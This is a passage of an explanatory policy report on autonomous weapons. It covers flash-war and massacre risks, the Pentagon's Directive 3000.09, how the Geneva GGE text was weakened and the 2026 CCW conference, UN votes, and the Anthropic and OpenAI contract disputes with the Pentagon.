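Removing soldiers from danger therefore seems to make small uses of force easier to start and, at least sometimes, easier to leave unanswered. But it does not explain major wars well. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine with a large army and kept fighting despite enormous casualties.

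Russell rejects the hope some people have that robots will fight each other and spare everyone else. If that were possible, he argues, countries could settle their disputes by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when the death and destruction become untenable for at least one side. Scharre agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". If they are right and fewer soldiers are at the front, more of that suffering could fall on civilians.

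Scharre also raises the possibility of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other too fast for people to intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no comparable authority can halt a war. The comparison is still only an analogy, and nobody has yet reported a battle that escalated in this way. Governments can also continue to require human approval for weapons that might start a war.

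### Barriers to a massacre

| Barrier | What autonomy changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding enough pilots | Removes most of this need | People to assemble, move and launch the weapons |
| Finding people willing to kill | Reduces the number to a small group | Members and suppliers who refuse or inform the police |
| Getting the weapons | Little directly | Cost, export controls and police work |
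| Keeping the plan secret | Fewer people can give it away | Months of preparation that investigators might notice |
| Recognising the victims | No person has to do this during the attack | The need for accurate data |
| Getting past defences | Jamming works less well, and more weapons can arrive at once | Interceptors, nets and shelter |

Most of these barriers were already low for a state with a large army. Autonomy matters more to a small group, whose biggest remaining problem is probably getting enough weapons. Scharre is right that no treaty can stop people from modifying hobby drones, but a workshop produces dozens of weapons, while a factory can produce millions. Russell notes in the podcast that about 75 million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands, although armies were the original customers.

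Russell therefore discusses a narrower ban than the ICRC's, covering only small anti-personnel weapons. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Major powers could keep their autonomous tanks and submarines, so they would have less reason to object. Russell considers a narrow ban better than nothing but much worse than a full one, because manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit and a black market would probably develop. He hopes self-interest will persuade governments, as it did in 1969, when Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons after scientists warned that such weapons would become cheap and widespread.

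Governments could settle much of the dispute with exercises using unarmed drones. Independent testers would vary the number of drones and record how many people each attack needed, including those who prepared it, and what share of the drones an ordinary city's defences stopped. If ten people could manage thousands of drones and most got through, Russell's fear would be well founded. If the number of people needed rose almost as fast as the number of drones, or cheap defences stopped nearly all the drones, Scharre's view would be much stronger. Governments could publish those two figures but should keep the details secret. In real conflicts, the clearest warning would be a handful of people launching a single attack with hundreds of self-targeting drones.

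## Which rules states and companies have accepted

Apart from the treaties on mines, no international agreement deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have written national policies and non-binding texts instead, and some companies restrict what armies may do with their software. Very few of these rules require a person to approve each strike.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has probably published the most detailed policy on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can do this by deciding where and when to release a weapon, so nobody has to approve its individual strikes.

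The directive does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires senior officials to review the less familiar ones before development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, for example, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request instructions from an operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

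An autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only equipment, and it defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Phalanx meets these conditions. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they do not choose a new target when they lose contact with their operator. A guided FPV drone would therefore need no senior review if it could only follow the target its pilot had locked on to.

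The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example has no link to an operator, so it would need the review. But the officials could approve it, and could also approve a weapon that hunts people.

The directive binds the American armed forces, but only as an order from their own leaders, who can rewrite it without asking Congress. Neither a foreign government nor a victim's family can enforce it.

Donald Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The government had not published a new version by late September, around the deadline, so outsiders could not tell what would change.

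Tan, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, adds that several requirements in the 2023 directive resemble ones that American diplomats helped to delete from the GGE's report in Geneva. For instance, the directive applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which call for traceable and reliable AI, to weapons that use AI. The American position is not necessarily hypocritical, because a government can drop its own policy when it likes, whereas wording in an international text may later become law. If the new directive also leaves these requirements out, that explanation will be much less convincing.

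Other governments have shorter policies. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but does not require a person to approve each attack. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The voluntary declaration calls for testing, training, oversight by senior officials and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not require human approval of individual strikes either.

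### The Geneva text before its last week

The GGE's draft of December 2025 went further than these policies. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful, and it listed measures that states should take to ensure this:

- put the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics
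- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Even this draft did not require a person to approve each strike. An officer could have complied with the whole list by setting limits before launch, much as Boulanin and colleagues propose.

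The measure on military objects was the first to be dropped, by July 2026, before the GGE's final session began. The ICRC treats the old wording as its own proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The measure was also the only one on the list that, read literally, could have stopped states from using them against people, since a soldier is not an object.

The drafts also became stricter in one respect during 2026. By the summer, they required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December text had mentioned by name.

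On 3 September the Chair removed another provision, under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed. He suggested that future negotiations might return to the provision. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the danger that transferred weapons would end up in the wrong hands.

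Most delegations that spoke that day were nevertheless ready to accept the new draft or something close to it. South Korea's delegate thought the Group had "reached our destination". Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. The United States praised the overall approach and called the remaining legal questions "really a technical exercise".

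### The last day

American and Russian diplomats then spent about 15 hours revising the draft, according to the *Washington Post* investigation, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The newspaper relied on documents and three people who knew about the discussions. They said the two delegations removed requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", for users to consider ethics, and for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike.

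NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes the *Post*'s report that the US and Russia each brought about 10 lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The deletion about reviewing targets matters most for human control, but the origin of the deleted wording is hard to trace. No provision in the December draft required a person to check each target. The closest provision called for a human assessment of legal obligations, including those affected by how a weapon identifies and selects targets. The deleted wording may have been a later version of that provision, or delegates may have added it in 2026.

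Other states besides the United States and Russia also wanted cuts. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compares a June draft with the final report and describes the debates in between. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct what it had done. Turkey objected that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was asking for weapons to be predictable, not absolutely predictable.

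Pakistan made the stronger argument in that exchange, because a state can require a tested error rate without demanding perfection. The complaint about unclear terms was reasonable, but the Nottingham definitions offered a way to clarify the terms without deleting them.

The Group also dropped a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Israel wanted to keep only "limit", arguing that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, and that surprises are common in war. The United States thought another paragraph already covered the point. Austria was baffled, because the ban had long been in the text and no delegation had objected. Israel was right about the wording, since Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks whose effects attackers cannot limit and does not mention anticipating them. In practice,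 though, it is hard to see how an officer could limit effects they could not anticipate.

Delegates also argued over the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control". Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", in which "human" describes both nouns. The adopted report refers to control and human judgement. Portugal and Pakistan opposed this order because it could allow a machine to exercise control. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

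The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. It relies mainly on Hankyoreh 21's comparison, Human Rights Watch's list of changes and the Chair's statements.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What lawful use needs | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Which law the use must comply with | International law, especially IHL | IHL |
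| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Dropped |
| Military objects only | Included | Dropped by July |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Dropped |
| Weapon changing its own mission | Not without human intervention | Dropped |
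| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Dropped |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named, but required in later drafts | Dropped |
| Review after a major modification | States should carry one out | Dropped |
| Legal review of new weapons | States should carry one out | Kept, within each state's existing obligations |
| Understanding the weapon | People should understand its capabilities, limits and expected effects | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
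| Responsibility and accountability | Remain with states and people | Measures on both kept |

The entry on mission parameters is less certain than the others. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey was still referring to a paragraph 36(d) on the subject a few hours before the report was adopted. If Hankyoreh 21 is right that the final report lacks this safeguard, delegates must have removed it that evening.

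The report is not binding, and it does not require a person to approve a strike. Some paragraphs use the word "must", but Turkey stated that these only reflect duties each state already has.

Austria told a later preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes, according to a United Nations transcript. It still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty, and Human Rights Watch agreed that the text was sufficient for that. This view is reasonable because negotiators could restore the deleted provisions, though they would need the consent of the governments that removed them as long as they worked by consensus.

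### Five nights in November

The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its members had to decide what the GGE should do next, and they wanted very different things.

A group of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, set out a plan on 22 October. Experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then present a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Many other states preferred a deadline of 2028.

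The United States and Russia still opposed binding rules, and Russia also raised procedural objections. Britain did not support the plan of 22 October. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiating is a loose criterion, but 98 would still be a large majority of the treaty's 128 members.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed:

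1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Few people seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became a protocol again, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
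4. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised that it would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the fourth version, and its head of delegation said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiation. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account may exaggerate how deliberate the obstruction was, but its description of the result matches the news reports.

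The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus and left open whether that instrument would be binding. The mandate places no limits on any army and leaves the question of who approves a strike to the future instrument.

Campaigners called the outcome a failure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it either positively or negatively. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to start negotiating an agreement before the end of 2026.

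The new mandate is a small step forward. The GGE was previously supposed to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), and now it is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But any member can still block the text, or accept it only if it is not binding. Russia and the United States gave up very little, since each can oppose a binding protocol in 2028 as it opposed a treaty mandate in 2026.

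### Votes without a veto

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block a resolution there. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to complete the GGE's set of elements with a view to future negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it. A year earlier the committee had passed another resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the United States did not vote against that one.

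These resolutions do not bind states and contain no rule about approving strikes. They show that most governments want the talks to produce a result, but not that those governments agree on what a treaty should forbid. A state can vote for negotiations and then oppose a ban on weapons that target people.

A majority in the Assembly could also start treaty negotiations without the consent of Russia or the United States, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that one.

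### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can restrict military uses of their products through contracts. These limits bind the customers who accept them, and the company can offer different terms to the next customer.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

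Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he did not oppose them on principle. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. They objected in principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces carried out. In their view, that was a matter for the law and the government, and a company's restrictions might interfere with an operation in progress.

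The Pentagon's assurance about its intentions was weaker than it sounded, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after a senior review, so "any lawful use" includes them. The officials had a stronger case that the government should decide rather than a company, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But when a company declines to supply one use, the government can still buy from someone else.

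Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The label could cost Anthropic business with military contractors.

The war with Iran began the next day. In its first 24 hours, American forces found almost 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by IANS. This would not have broken Anthropic's rule if people decided on the strikes. The rule covered weapons that attack without a person, and it set no minimum time for reviewing the software's proposals.

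Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned how the government had treated a supplier, not whether the military may use AI in autonomous weapons.

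### What other companies promise

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said the military would not use its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published rules this out only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires human judgement in a weapon's design and use but not approval of each strike, so the clause might permit any autonomous weapon that passes the senior review.

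OpenAI pointed to two further safeguards. The contract refers to the directive as it stood in 2023, which should protect the clause if the Pentagon weakens its policy. The models also run only in data centres, not on the weapons. That would prevent them from operating a drone that has lost its connection, though they could still send targets to one that is connected.

Anthropic's limit comes closer than any government policy described here to requiring a person to take part in every decision to strike, but it applies only to weapons that use Claude. Companies can also drop their limits, as Google did in February 2025 when it abandoned its promise not to design AI for weapons. It had made that promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but a buyer could still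 attach a gun to one.

None of these contracts affects drones such as the Russian V2U, which reportedly runs widely available software. An army that wants a similar weapon does not need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a company that refuses to help will probably have little effect on whether the weapon gets built.
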